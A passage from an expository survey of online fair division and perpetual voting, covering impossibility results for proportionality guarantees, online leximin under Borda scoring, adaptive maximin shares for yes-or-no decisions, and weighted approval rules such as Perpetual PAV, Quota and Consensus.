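In the second pair, voter 1 wins 1 out of a possible 2, exactly half, so her surplus returns to 1. Voter 2 wins 7/8 out of a possible 15/8, which is 1/16 less than half, so her surplus falls from 15/16 to 14/16. In every later pair, one of the voters again loses 1/16, though the rule can choose which one. After 33 pairs, the two surpluses add up to 2 − 33/16 = −1/16, so at least one is negative. The construction takes 69 rounds, including three reserved for carrying out the threat.

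An offline rule could compensate voter 2 by occasionally letting her win both rounds of a pair. If an online rule did this, voter 1's surplus would fall to 1/16, and the adversary could then use the three rounds described above to break the guarantee. The two constructions always last 3 and 69 rounds, so the impossibility results also hold for semi-online rules.

Neoh, Peters and Teh (2025), in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, report a flaw in Kahana and Hazon's construction for Prop1. The steps above appear sound, but the result does not depend on them because Neoh and colleagues derive it from a 2018 lower bound by Benadè and co-authors, which needs only two voters and bounded values.

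### Private goods that arrive one by one

In both proofs, each round benefits exactly one voter, so choosing a winner is equivalent to giving an item to one of two people. The impossibility results therefore also apply to online division of private goods, where each item must go to someone as soon as it arrives.

He, Procaccia, Psomas and Zeng had studied that problem in *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* (2019). They required envy-freeness up to one item after every arrival, which means that anyone who envies another person would stop doing so if one item were removed from that person's bundle. An online rule that knows nothing about future items cannot maintain this without taking items back. Kahana and Hazon's result is stronger in this respect because Prop1 is a weaker requirement.

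Any online rule for private goods that guarantees RRS, Prop1 or a fraction of either can be turned into an online rule for collective choice with the same guarantee. We treat the right to decide each round as an item, which a voter values at her peak for that round. The private-goods rule then assigns each round to a voter, who chooses her favourite alternative. She gets her peak in the rounds she decides and zero or more in the others. The guarantee still holds because RRS and the proportional share depend only on her peaks. As with offline round robin, however, the resulting series may not be Pareto optimal.

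### How large a fraction of Prop1 is possible

Kahana and Hazon's second theorem leaves open whether an online rule could guarantee a constant fraction α of Prop1. *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* (2025) examined such approximations for private goods. Two papers from September 2026 independently showed that no online rule can guarantee any constant fraction without information about the future.

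Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, prove this for any number of voters from two up and every positive α. The result also covers a weaker requirement that lets each voter change the outcomes of k rounds, for any fixed k. Changing k of the rounds a voter lost gains her at most k times as much as changing the one most valuable to her. A rule that guaranteed a fraction α with k changes would therefore guarantee at least α/k with one change, which is impossible.

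Neoh and Teh's adversary tracks a similar surplus for each of two voters, but counts only α times the proportional share and divides the result by the voter's highest peak among the rounds she has lost. If a voter loses a round worth far more than everything before it, this ratio moves close to 1 − α/2 regardless of earlier rounds. The adversary uses such rounds to keep resetting voter 2's ratio, while each cycle lowers voter 1's by at least a fixed amount. Once both ratios are below α/2, the adversary adds a final round worth as much to each voter as the best round she has lost, and whoever loses this final round falls short of the guarantee.

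The impossible fraction can still depend on the length of the series. Du and Sun (2026), in *Online Fair Division*, give a deterministic online rule for private goods that guarantees a fraction on the order of 1/log(nT), even if it does not know T. Applied to rounds instead of items, it works as follows:

1. For each voter, calculate a debt: 1/(4n) of the sum of her peaks so far, minus her peaks in the rounds she has decided.
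2. Divide the debt by her highest peak so far, and give her a weight that grows exponentially with the result. A correction lowers the weight each time she reaches a new highest peak.
3. Let the voter decide for whom doing so makes the largest difference to her weight.

The combined potential, which includes these weights and a reserve for future corrections, never rises above n. This limits each voter's debt after t rounds to (4/3) ln(nt(t + 1)) times her highest peak. She has either decided the round with that peak or can name it as the round to change, so the limit on her debt translates into a fraction of Prop1 of at least

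1 / (4 + (16/3) ln(nt(t + 1)))

For two voters and 1,000 rounds, this is about 1.2%. The guarantee is small, but it holds after every round and for every possible input.

Du and Sun also show that no deterministic online rule can do much better in long series. For sufficiently large T, some input limits the rule to a fraction of at most 4n log log T / log T. With n fixed, this differs from their guarantee by a factor on the order of log log T. But the upper bound is of little use for series of ordinary length, because with natural logarithms and two voters it drops below 1 only after about 200 billion rounds. Exact Prop1 already fails within 69 rounds.

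Du and Sun report that another 2026 paper, Kahana, Segal-Halevi and Hazon's *Perpetual Fully-Online Approximate Fairness*, gives a deterministic rule that limits the absolute shortfall. After t items, each person's shortfall is at most a multiple of the most valuable item she missed, and for a fixed number of people that multiple is on the order of √t. This implies a fraction of Prop1 on the order of 1/√T, which is weaker than Du and Sun's guarantee in long series. Like theirs, the rule needs no information about future items and works against an adversary who reacts to earlier decisions.

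### Known totals and other information about the future

The running surplus can shrink because every new round increases a voter's proportional share. If a rule is given the sum of each voter's peaks in advance, the share is fixed from the start. Neoh and colleagues show that this information is enough to guarantee exact Prop1 for any number of people. Their algorithm uses the most valuable item outside a person's bundle, which is the item Prop1 lets her add, to determine when to stop serving her. The guarantee weakens as the error in the totals grows.

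Known totals do not make every offline guarantee possible. Neoh and colleagues prove that no online rule can guarantee any positive fraction of envy-freeness up to one item for three or more people. For two people, their rule satisfies it exactly and also gives each person at least half her maximin share, the most she could secure by dividing all the items into two bundles and receiving the worse one. This share is at least RRS, because she could rank the items by value and deal them alternately into the two bundles, so the rule also guarantees at least half of RRS.

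Neoh and colleagues prove that an online rule can guarantee full RRS if it knows each person's list of values, even if it doesn't know the order in which they will appear. They prove the same for any other minimum-value guarantee that offline rules can meet.

Given only each voter's highest peak in advance, an online rule can guarantee a constant fraction of Prop1. The rule can count on this peak from the start because the voter will either win that round or can choose it as the one to change. Du and Sun obtain a fraction of 1/2, and Neoh and Teh raise it to 19/30. If the rule is also given a bound κ on how many of the n voters care about any one round, the fraction rises to n/(n + κ) whenever that is larger, for example 5/6 with ten voters and κ = 2.

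A deterministic rule cannot guarantee exact Prop1 even if it knows each person's highest value. Du and Sun construct series of at most 518 items for two people, each with a known highest value of 1, on which no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/33,152 of Prop1. This is the best known upper bound, and it is far above 19/30. Du and Sun also give a rule that guarantees half of Prop1 if the predicted highest values are correct and a fraction on the order of 1/log(nT) if they are arbitrarily wrong.

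| Known before round 1 | Fraction of Prop1 a deterministic online or semi-online rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | no constant; order of 1/log(nT) |
| The horizon | no constant |
| Each voter's highest peak | at least 19/30, but less than 1 |
| The sum of each voter's peaks | 1 |
| Each voter's peaks, but not their order | 1, together with full RRS |

### Randomness and revisable decisions

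Randomising does not help against an adversary who sees each decision before choosing the next round. Neoh and Teh's adversary has a strategy that works against every possible sequence of winners, so it forces a violation with probability 1. Fixing the input in advance does not help a deterministic rule, so an improvement requires both a randomised rule and an input that does not depend on the rule's choices.

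The simplest such rule lets a randomly chosen voter decide each round. Every voter then gets at least 1/n of her peak in expectation, so her expected utility is at least her proportional share. But the actual result can violate Prop1 for a voter. If two opposed voters face three rounds of equal value, each has a one-in-eight chance of this happening because she decides none of the rounds.

Neoh and Teh report a result from *Approximate Proportionality in Online Fair Division* that limits this risk. If the input is fixed in advance, random assignment gives everyone a fraction of Prop1 on the order of 1/log(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike Du and Sun's deterministic guarantee, this fraction does not shrink as the series gets longer. Neoh and Teh show that choosing only among people who value the item can increase this fraction if few people want the same item.

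Fairness is easier still to achieve if the values themselves are random. Neoh and colleagues cite 2022 work by Benadè and co-authors showing that it is achievable with high probability when people's values come from shared distributions, even if the rule uses only how items rank and not their exact values. For example, suppose all values are independent draws from the same bounded distribution, and each item goes to the person for whom it ranks highest among her values. Everyone gets about 1/n of the items, and those she gets are better than average for her. This advantage grows in proportion to T, while random fluctuations grow only like √T, so in a long series everyone is likely to exceed her proportional share.

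A rule that can revise earlier decisions avoids the impossibility. It could rerun offline round robin after every new round and replace all earlier winners, though this might change many decisions. For private goods, He and colleagues show that with two people and no information about the future, maintaining envy-freeness up to one item after every arrival requires a number of reallocations proportional to T. For three or more people, they give a rule that needs at most on the order of T^(3/2) reallocations. A group can revise decisions about shared equipment, but not about meals it has already eaten.

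### Limits on the size of the values

The impossibility for RRS still holds when all values must lie between 0 and 1, because dividing every number in the three-round example by 400 meets this requirement and changes nothing else. Neoh and Teh also prove their result for values between 0 and 1, even if the rule is given the number of rounds in advance.

Bounded values help if the aim is to limit the absolute shortfall. Neoh and Teh credit Benadè and co-authors with an online rule from 2018 that makes envy per item approach zero as the number of items grows. A person who envies nobody by more than E is at most E below her proportional share, so the average shortfall per round also approaches zero. This guarantee is useful to someone whose peaks are usually close to 1, but it may mean little to someone whose peaks are all close to 0.

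An online rule can guarantee each voter a fraction of her RRS if the ratio between her highest and lowest peaks is limited. Suppose no peak is more than ten times as large as another peak of the same voter. If voters take turns deciding the rounds as they come up, each decides at least T/n rounds, rounded down. Her RRS is the sum of that many peaks, so she gets at least a tenth of it even if she decides only her least valuable rounds. This guarantee doesn't apply to the three-round example because voter 2's peaks range from 0.05 to 400, a ratio of 8,000. If a voter's peaks are all equal, taking turns gives her the full RRS.

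## Online guarantees for rankings scored by position and for yes-or-no decisions

All of a voter's peaks are equal when she ranks the alternatives and the rule turns her ranking into points by position. With m alternatives, her favourite gets m − 1 points, her second choice m − 2, and so on down to 0 for her last choice. These are Borda valuations, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Every voter's peak is m − 1 in every round, so all voters have the same proportional share and the same RRS:

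Prop = T(m − 1)/n

RRS = (T/n rounded down) × (m − 1)

Fixed points are a strong assumption, because each step down a ranking lowers a voter's score by the same amount and she cannot report that one round matters more to her than another. A vegetarian who ranks two steakhouses at the bottom still gets a point if the less bad one is chosen. Hazon and colleagues give group guarantees for rankings that do not use point values. An online rule can meet some of these guarantees, but others require all preferences in advance. Points do allow a strong online guarantee for individuals, since Kahana and Hazon prove that online leximin always leaves every voter less than one point short of her proportional share.

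### The counting lemma

Suppose we give each voter i a target of xᵢ points for the coming round, where the targets are nonnegative integers that add up to m − 1. Then some alternative meets every target, however the voters rank the alternatives.

Voter i's target of xᵢ points rules out exactly xᵢ alternatives, the ones she scores from 0 to xᵢ − 1. Together the voters rule out at most m − 1 of the m alternatives, so at least one alternative meets every voter's target.

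| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With targets of 2, 1 and 1, voter 1 rules out d and e, voter 2 rules out a, and voter 3 rules out b, so only c remains. With targets of 1, 2 and 1, voters 2 and 3 both rule out b, so c and d remain. Targets of 4, 0 and 0 leave only a, voter 1's favourite. Letting one voter decide a round is therefore the extreme case of the lemma, in which she gets all m − 1 points of the budget.

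The budget cannot be any larger. If two voters have opposite rankings, every alternative gives them m − 1 points in total, so no alternative meets targets that add up to m.

### Online leximin

In each round, online leximin applies the leximin comparison to the totals each alternative would produce. Its guarantee can be understood through a hypothetical process that deals out m − 1 points per round, one at a time, always to a voter who has the fewest so far. After t rounds of this process, exactly r voters hold q + 1 points and the rest hold q, where q and r are the quotient and remainder when t(m − 1) is divided by n.

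The points dealt in one round add up to m − 1, so by the counting lemma some alternative gives every voter at least what she was dealt. A rule that always picks such an alternative keeps each voter's total at or above the total she was dealt. Online leximin may pick a different alternative, but after every round each voter still has at least q points, and at least r voters have at least q + 1.

1. Suppose this is true after some round. Assign the r larger holdings to voters whose totals cover them, so that everyone has at least the points in her holding.
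2. Deal the next m − 1 points. By the counting lemma, some alternative covers them, and choosing it would keep the statement true.
3. Leximin picks an alternative whose totals rank at least as high. If those totals broke the statement, either someone would have less than q or more than n − r voters would have exactly q. In both cases they would rank below the totals from step 2.

After every round, each voter therefore has at least her proportional share rounded down. She has her full share whenever n divides t(m − 1). RRS follows because a voter's RRS is a whole number no larger than her proportional share. Prop1 follows because a voter below her share must have missed her favourite at least once, and getting it would have earned her at least one more point.

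No rule can guarantee a constant bound smaller than one point. Suppose there is one round with n voters and n alternatives, and each voter ranks a different alternative last. Whichever alternative wins, some voter gets 0, while her proportional share is (n − 1)/n. With 100 voters, she is 0.99 points short. Even an offline rule can't avoid this, because there is only one round.

The rule often does better than its guarantee. With the rankings in the table, it picks d in round 1, giving totals of 1, 3 and 4 points. If the rankings are the same in round 2, it picks b, which brings everyone to 4 points, compared with a proportional share of 8/3.

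The proof also works when the number of alternatives changes from round to round, because in each round we can deal one point fewer than the number of alternatives. A round with 401 alternatives can then be worth 200 times as much as a round with three, so large differences between rounds are not enough to make an online rule fail. The adversary in the impossibility proofs for arbitrary valuations could also do two things that Borda valuations rule out. It could make a round important to one voter and trivial to the other, and it could offer high-stakes rounds without any compromise.

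### Online round robin and online maximum Nash welfare

Under Borda valuations, online round robin gives the same guarantees as the offline version, RRS and Prop1, because a voter's top choice is worth the same in every round. However, it can leave a voter almost m − 1 points below their proportional share.

Suppose ten voters rank eleven alternatives in each of nine rounds. The first nine voters share one ranking, and the tenth has the opposite ranking and the last turn. The series ends before her turn, so she gets 0 points, although her proportional share is 9. Online leximin would have given her at least 9. The shortfall cannot exceed m − 1 points, because under Prop1 changing one round is enough to make up the difference, and no round is worth more than m − 1.

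Online MNW picks the alternative that gives the highest product of totals so far. In an example from Kahana and Hazon, four voters have the same rankings in all six rounds:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Voters 2, 3 and 4, each | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both online and offline MNW choose c6 every time. Voter 1 gets 6 points and the others get 30 each, for a product of 162,000. Giving voter 1 her favourite once would change the totals to 10, 25, 25 and 25 and lower the product to 156,250. Her proportional share is 7.5, so she ends 1.5 points short. The rule also fails RRS here, because after four rounds she has 4 points but her RRS is 5.

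In larger versions of the example, voter 1 falls (m − 3)/2 points short of her share, so no constant bounds the shortfall. With 101 voters, 103 alternatives and 5,050 rounds, she falls 50 points short but still gets 5,050 of her 5,100-point share, about 99%. Kahana and Hazon leave open whether online MNW satisfies Prop1 under Borda valuations.

MNW also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose two voters value a at 5 and 0, and both value b at 1. The products are 0 and 1, so MNW picks b. Adding one point to every value changes the products to 6 and 4, so MNW picks a. When scoring a ranking, giving last place 1 point is as natural as giving it 0. Leximin makes the same choices either way.

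### The remaining advantage of offline leximin

Offline leximin meets the same one-point bound, and it also satisfies Max-Possible-Prop and Pareto optimality. No online rule satisfies Max-Possible-Prop, even with two alternatives and two rounds. Kahana and Hazon's proof uses four voters, whose favourites are as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2, version X | Round 2, version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | a | a |
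| Voter 2 | a | b | a |
| Voter 3 | b | b | a |
| Voter 4 | b | b | b |

Each voter's proportional share is half a point, so she needs at least one win. Only a followed by b gives everyone a win in version X, and only b followed by a does in version Y. Online and semi-online rules have the same information in round 1 of both versions, so any such rule leaves someone with nothing in at least one of them.

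The voter who gets nothing in this example is only half a point short, so the one-point bound holds. The bound guarantees little in a short series with few alternatives, where a voter's whole share may be less than a point, but in a long series one point is negligible.

Online leximin can also waste points. In the earlier table with three voters, it gave everyone 4 points over two rounds of the same rankings, but choosing a and then e would have given them 4, 4 and 5. Kahana and Hazon give an example with two voters and nine alternatives where online leximin and online MNW both choose the same compromise twice, giving each voter 8 points in total. Each voter's favourite is worth 8 to her and 1 to the other, so choosing each favourite once would have given both voters 9.

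| Rule, with Borda valuations | Points short of the proportional share | RRS | Prop1 | Max-Possible-Prop | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline leximin | less than 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Online leximin | less than 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Online round robin | up to almost m − 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Online MNW | (m − 3)/2 or more in some cases | no | open | no | no |

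### Full proportionality in long series

Kahana and Hazon conjecture that for any number of voters and alternatives, leximin gives every voter her full proportional share once the series is long enough. No later paper appears to have settled the conjecture, but elementary arguments settle it for offline leximin.

With two voters, the conjecture fails if m is even. Suppose the voters have opposite rankings in every round and T is odd. Every alternative gives them m − 1 points in total, so their totals add up to T(m − 1), which is odd. Each voter's proportional share is half of that, but totals are whole numbers, so one voter always falls at least half a point short. If m is odd, the proportional share is a whole number and both versions of leximin always deliver it.

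With three or more voters, the conjecture is true for offline leximin. Pick a random alternative in every round. Each voter then gets (m − 1)/2 points per round on average, while her proportional share grows by only (m − 1)/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random amounts strays from its average, the chance that a given voter ends below her share is at most

exp(−2T(1/2 − 1/n)²)

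Once n times this number is below 1, at least one series of choices gives every voter her share, and offline leximin finds such a series. Twenty rounds are enough for three voters and twelve for four, regardless of the number of alternatives.

This argument doesn't cover online leximin, which might not find the series. A different argument works when there are only two alternatives, because one of them always pleases at least half of the worst-off voters. The number of voters at the lowest total therefore at least halves every round until it reaches zero. In a group of 1,000, the lowest total rises at least once every ten rounds, whereas the proportional share rises by one only every 1,000 rounds. For three or more voters and more than two alternatives, the question seems to be open for online leximin, apart from easy cases such as when n divides m − 1.

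### A share that counts agreement

A yes-or-no decision is a round with two alternatives in which each voter wants one and gets value 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. These are Borda valuations with m = 2, so the guarantees above ensure each voter at least T/n wins, rounded down.

Gafni and Golan's proposed share also accounts for a voter's agreement with the others. One of their applications is decentralised autonomous organisations, which manage shared funds on a blockchain and whose members may vote on thousands of proposals. A minority that keeps losing can leave, which concentrates power among those who stay.

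It is a version of the maximin share, in which a voter divides the rounds into n bundles and an adversary assigns one to each voter. Conitzer and colleagues had earlier defined a version that counts only the rounds in the voter's own bundle. With yes-or-no decisions, that share is again T/n rounded down.

Gafni and Golan's adaptive maximin share also counts the rounds in other bundles in which she agrees with the voter who decides. For voter i it is

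MMSᵢ = max over bundles of min over assignments of (rounds in which i agrees with the voter who decides)

Suppose three voters face the following three decisions, and the same pattern comes up three times, for nine rounds in all:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes |

Voter 3 can put one copy of the pattern in each bundle. She wins three rounds in her own bundle, one in voter 2's and none in voter 1's, whichever bundle each of them gets. Her adaptive share is 4, and the same calculation gives 5 for voter 1 and 6 for voter 2. Each voter's proportional share is 3.

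A voter's adaptive share is at most the number of rounds she would win on average if a randomly chosen voter decided each one. This is because the adversary's worst assignment is at least as bad for her as a random assignment, in which each voter is equally likely to decide any given round. If k of the n voters, including her, want the same result in a round, that round adds k/n to her average.

No rule can guarantee that average. If four voters face two decisions and each has a different combination of yes and no, everyone's average is 1, but any outcome leaves one of them with no wins. The adaptive share here is 0, because the adversary can always find opponents to decide both rounds.

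### Three voters online, four voters offline

With two voters, a rule can follow their shared choice when they agree and alternate which voter wins when they disagree. For three voters, Gafni and Golan's online rule follows unanimous votes. Otherwise, it separately counts, for each voter, the rounds in which she disagrees with the other two. The majority wins the first two of these rounds, the lone voter wins the third, and the cycle repeats.

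Let C be the number of unanimous rounds and dᵢ the number in which voter i stands alone. Voter 1 wins

C + (2d₂/3 rounded up) + (2d₃/3 rounded up) + (d₁/3 rounded down)

Without the rounding, this is her random-voter average. Only one term rounds down, which lowers her total by less than one win, so she gets at least the average rounded down. Her adaptive share is a whole number no larger than the average, so she gets at least that too. In the nine-round example, the rule gives the three voters 5, 6 and 4 wins.

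Four voters can also split two against two, in three ways depending on whom voter 1 agrees with. Gafni and Golan prove that a rule cannot guarantee more than 4/5 of the adaptive share if it decides each kind of split by its own fixed repeating pattern, as the rule for three voters does. For example, if each two-against-two split occurs once, some patterns make one voter lose all three rounds. She agrees with each of the others in one round, so by putting all three rounds in one bundle she can claim at least one win. Patterns that avoid this problem fail on other inputs.

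Their offline rule for four voters sets some ties aside:

1. If a tied split occurs an odd number of times, set its last occurrence aside.
2. Alternate the winners in the remaining occurrences of each tied split.
3. When one voter stands alone against three, let the majority win three times and the lone voter the fourth time, and repeat.
4. If someone is now below her random-voter average, let her decide the rounds set aside. If nobody is, let any one voter decide them.

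At most one voter can be below her average at step 4. Suppose the number of rounds in which a voter stands alone leaves a remainder of s when divided by 4. The incomplete cycle then leaves her s/4 of a win short and gives each of the others an extra s/4. She is below her average overall only if her remainder is larger than the other three combined, which cannot be true of two voters at once.

If three ties were set aside, the voter who decides them wins all three, and each of the others wins the one in which she agrees with the deciding voter. This is enough because three more ties raise a voter's average by only 1.5, and the adaptive share rounds the result down. When only one or two ties were set aside, Gafni and Golan need a more detailed analysis of the adversary's assignments. The rule must be offline because it depends on which occurrence of a split is the last.

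### Seven or more voters

Gafni and Golan prove that no online rule can guarantee the adaptive share for seven or more voters. Their adversary pushes the rule into deciding too many rounds in favour of small minorities:

1. The adversary presents up to n rounds in which voter 1, with at most one ally, opposes everyone else. Voter 1 can put each round in a separate bundle and claim one win, so the rule must eventually side with her.
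2. The adversary then repeats each of the earlier splits until it has occurred n times. The voters' shares now force the rule to divide the wins in these rounds exactly in proportion to the size of each side. This leaves no surplus to compensate those who lost when voter 1 won.
3. The same procedure with another voter forces a second win for a small minority.
4. If the two minorities have no member in common, any voter outside both already has a valid complaint. She lost both rounds but agreed with every other voter in at least one of them, so she can put them in one bundle and claim a win.
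5. If the minorities overlap, the adversary presents further rounds with minorities of two. Each time, a voter in the minority has a claim the rule can only meet by siding with her. In the end, voters other than voter 1 have won n of these rounds each, but are entitled to at least (n − 2)² + 2.

With seven voters, she wins 7 decisions instead of at least 27. Knowing the number of rounds in advance doesn't help, because the adversary can fill any remaining rounds with unanimous decisions, which raise everyone's share by as much as they can raise her number of wins. The proof needs seven voters only for an inequality in the second balancing stage, so the true threshold may be lower.

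### MNW and the cases that remain open

MNW often follows the majority where the adaptive share would give a minority some wins. Gafni and Golan give an example with three voters and 15 rounds. Voter 1 is outvoted by the other two in nine rounds, and voters 2 and 3 are each outvoted in three. The adaptive shares are 7, 9 and 9. MNW follows the majority in every round, which gives the voters 6, 12 and 12 wins and a product of 864. One more win for voter 1 would make the totals 7, 11 and 11 and lower the product to 847.

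The difference can be much greater in larger groups. Gafni and Golan construct a case in which voter 1 has about a third of the group on her side in most rounds but loses all of those rounds under MNW. She gets only about 6/n of her adaptive share, or roughly 6% in a group of 100.

| Number of voters | Online rule for the full adaptive share | Offline rule for the full adaptive share |
|---|---|---|
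| 2 or 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | open | yes |
| 5 or 6 | open | open |
| 7 or more | impossible | open |

Gafni and Golan say in their introduction that no online rule can succeed for four voters, but their theorem covers only rules that follow a fixed pattern for each split. An online rule that takes all earlier rounds into account when it decides a tie might still succeed.

They also ask whether any rule guarantees a good fraction of the adaptive share in larger groups. In a long series, letting a random voter decide each round does so with high probability if the input is fixed in advance. Each voter's expected number of wins is at least her adaptive share and at least T/n, and her actual number is unlikely to be far below the expected one. A standard Chernoff bound, which limits such deviations, shows that some series of choices gives everyone at least a fraction 1 − ε of her share whenever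 T is greater than 2n ln(n)/ε². With ten voters, 185 rounds are enough for some series to give everyone at least half her share. The open question therefore concerns shorter series and deterministic online rules.

Gafni and Golan also consider a simpler target, that every voter wins at least half of all rounds, rounded down. This is always possible with three voters. Their rule uses the total number of rounds, but an online rule can reach the target without it by repeatedly following the majority in one round and letting the outvoted voter decide the next. Each voter then wins at least one round in every pair. With four voters, the target is impossible even offline when there are two decisions and each voter wants a different combination of yes and no.

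## How long and how often an online rule can leave a voter dissatisfied

A guarantee about a voter's total number of wins allows very long losing streaks. Suppose a rule for ten voters ensures that, after every round, each voter has won at least a tenth of the rounds so far, rounded down. A voter who wins the first 20 rounds can then lose the next 189. If the rounds are weekly dinners, this losing streak lasts more than three years, and she may stop coming well before it ends.

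Lackner proposed three requirements for online rules with approval ballots, one of which limits dry spells. A dry spell is a series of consecutive rounds in which a voter doesn't approve the winner. A rule has a dry-spell guarantee of d if no voter ever has a dry spell of d rounds, where d may depend only on the number of voters. Lackner assumes that every voter approves at least one alternative in each round, since no winner could end the dry spell of a voter who approves none.

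The second requirement, simple proportionality, applies when each of n voters approves one alternative and casts the same ballot in n successive rounds. An alternative with s supporters must then win exactly s rounds. The third, independence of uncontroversial decisions, covers rounds in which exactly one alternative has everyone's approval. Adding such a round must not change the winner of any other round. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could influence a disputed vote by scheduling an undisputed one before it.

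### Weights based on wins or losses

Most of Lackner's rules are weighted approval methods. Every voter starts with a weight of 1, and the alternative whose supporters have the largest total weight wins the round. The weights then change depending on which voters won. In *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2023) study two classes that are easy to explain to voters. In a win-based method, a voter's weight depends only on how many rounds she has won, and in a loss-based method only on how many she has lost.

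Perpetual PAV is win-based and gives a voter with w wins a weight of 1/(w + 1). Perpetual Unit-Cost is loss-based and adds 1 to a voter's weight for each loss. Suppose six friends vote six times. Three of them always approve only a, and the other three always approve one alternative each: b, c and d respectively. Ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet.

| Round | Perpetual PAV: totals for a, b, c, d | Winner | Unit-Cost: totals for a, b, c, d | Winner |
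|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | a | 3, 1, 1, 1 | a |
| 2 | 1.5, 1, 1, 1 | a | 3, 2, 2, 2 | a |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |
| 4 | 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | b | 3, 4, 4, 4 | b |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.5, 1, 1 | c | 6, 4, 5, 5 | a |
| 6 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | d | 6, 5, 6, 6 | a |

Perpetual PAV gives *a* its three rounds and the others one each. Unit-Cost gives *a* five rounds, and *a* would win four of the first five however we broke the ties. When *a* loses round 4, its three supporters together gain 3 in weight, while each lone voter gains only 1 per loss.

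Lackner and Maly prove that no loss-based method satisfies simple proportionality. If one voter opposes k others, she must win exactly once in k + 1 rounds, so weights cannot grow much faster than the number of losses. If two voters oppose k − 1 others, they must win twice, so weights cannot grow much more slowly either. Suppose k voters agree while another k all want different things. By the time the bloc has lost k − 1 rounds, its total weight is on the order of k², but a lone voter's weight is only on the order of k. For large k, the last lone voter therefore never wins the one round that proportionality requires.

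Some win-based methods do satisfy simple proportionality. Let G(x) be the weight of a voter with x wins. The exact condition is

x · G(x) < (y + 1) · G(y) for all whole numbers x, y ≥ 0

The left side is the total weight of a bloc of x voters that already has its x wins, and the right side is the total weight of a bloc of y + 1 voters that is still one win short. Perpetual PAV meets the condition because the left side is x/(x + 1) and the right side is always 1.

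Neither class has a dry-spell guarantee, because these methods count wins or losses without regard to when they happened. Suppose voters 1 and 2 disagree for 100 rounds, and voter 3 sides with each of them in turn. Under Perpetual PAV, voter 3 wins all 100 rounds and the others win 50 each. If voters 1 and 2 then agree with each other and against her, she loses at least 151 rounds in a row. She has still won about 40% of rounds overall, so the dry spell partly offsets her earlier luck.

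### Rules that limit dry spells

Perpetual Reset adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win. Lackner proves a dry-spell guarantee of 2n − 2, and dry spells of 2n − 3 rounds can occur. But the rule fails simple proportionality. In the example with six friends, it chooses a, a, a, b, a, c, so the supporter of d never wins.

Serial dictatorship has a guarantee of n rounds, which is the best possible because n voters who all want different things cannot all win in fewer. It also satisfies simple proportionality. But it considers only one ballot in each round, even if all the other voters agree on something else. In a 2021 preprint, Lackner and Maly prove that every rule with a guarantee of n has inputs of any length on which one voter overrules all the others in every round. Any rule with a dry-spell guarantee must sometimes let one voter overrule the rest, because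 a voter at the limit has to win the next round even if everyone else wants something she rejects.

### Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus

Lackner recommends two rules that use more information than a voter's own wins and losses. Under Perpetual Quota, a voter's support in a round is the largest share of the group that approves any one alternative she approves. Her quota is the sum of her support over all rounds up to and including the current one. Her weight is her quota minus her wins so far, or zero if that is negative. In the earlier example, the quota of each supporter of a grows by 1/2 per round, and the quota of each other voter grows by 1/6. The rule chooses a, b, a, c, a, d, which spreads the wins more evenly over time than Perpetual PAV does.

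After each round, Perpetual Consensus raises every voter's weight by 1 and subtracts a total of n, split equally among the winning alternative's supporters with positive weight. Weights can become negative, and the rule ignores such voters until their weight is positive again. In the example it chooses a, b, a, c, d, a. The weights always add up to n, so nobody can gain an unlimited advantage, while a voter who keeps losing gains 1 per round. Lackner uses this to derive a dry-spell guarantee of (n² + 3n)/4. For 20 voters that is 115 rounds, compared with 38 for Perpetual Reset. He leaves open whether a bound proportional to n holds.

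Under Perpetual PAV, a unanimous round can delay a minority's win in later disputed rounds. If three voters always want a and one always wants b, the rule chooses a, a, a, b over four rounds. If a unanimous round comes first, every voter starts the disputed rounds with a weight of 1/2, and a wins all four. Perpetual Quota avoids this delay because a unanimous round adds 1 to both the quota and the wins of every voter.

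Perpetual Consensus also satisfies independence, but only while all weights are positive. Lackner's argument for independence is that everyone gains 1 and loses 1 in a unanimous round, but a voter whose weight is not positive loses nothing. Suppose voter 1 wants a and voter 2 wants b in every contested round, and ties go to a. After a wins the first round, their weights are 0 and 2, so b wins the second. If a unanimous decision comes in between, voter 1 loses nothing and voter 2 loses the full 2. Both then have a weight of 1, and a wins again. Reducing voter 1's weight as well would fix this example, but then a frequent winner's weight could fall without limit and she could face an arbitrarily long dry spell.

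The table also includes approval voting, Perpetual Equality and Perpetual Nash. Approval voting always picks the alternative with the most approvals. The other two correspond to online leximin and online MNW for approval ballots.

| Online rule | Simple proportionality | Independence of uncontroversial decisions | Dry-spell guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | no | yes | none |
| Perpetual Unit-Cost | no | yes | none |
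| Perpetual Equality | no | yes | none |
| Perpetual PAV | yes | no | none |
| Perpetual Nash | yes | no | none |
| Perpetual Reset | no | no | 2n − 2 |
| Serial dictatorship | yes | no | n |
| Perpetual Quota | yes | yes | none |
| Perpetual Consensus | yes | only while all weights are positive | (n² + 3n)/4 |

These rules also assume that everyone votes every time. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* that if absence counts as an empty ballot, Perpetual Consensus raises an absent voter's weight by 1 each round and never reduces it. A voter who misses ten rounds returns with ten extra units of weight, even if she liked all ten decisions.

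### Quotas for closed groups

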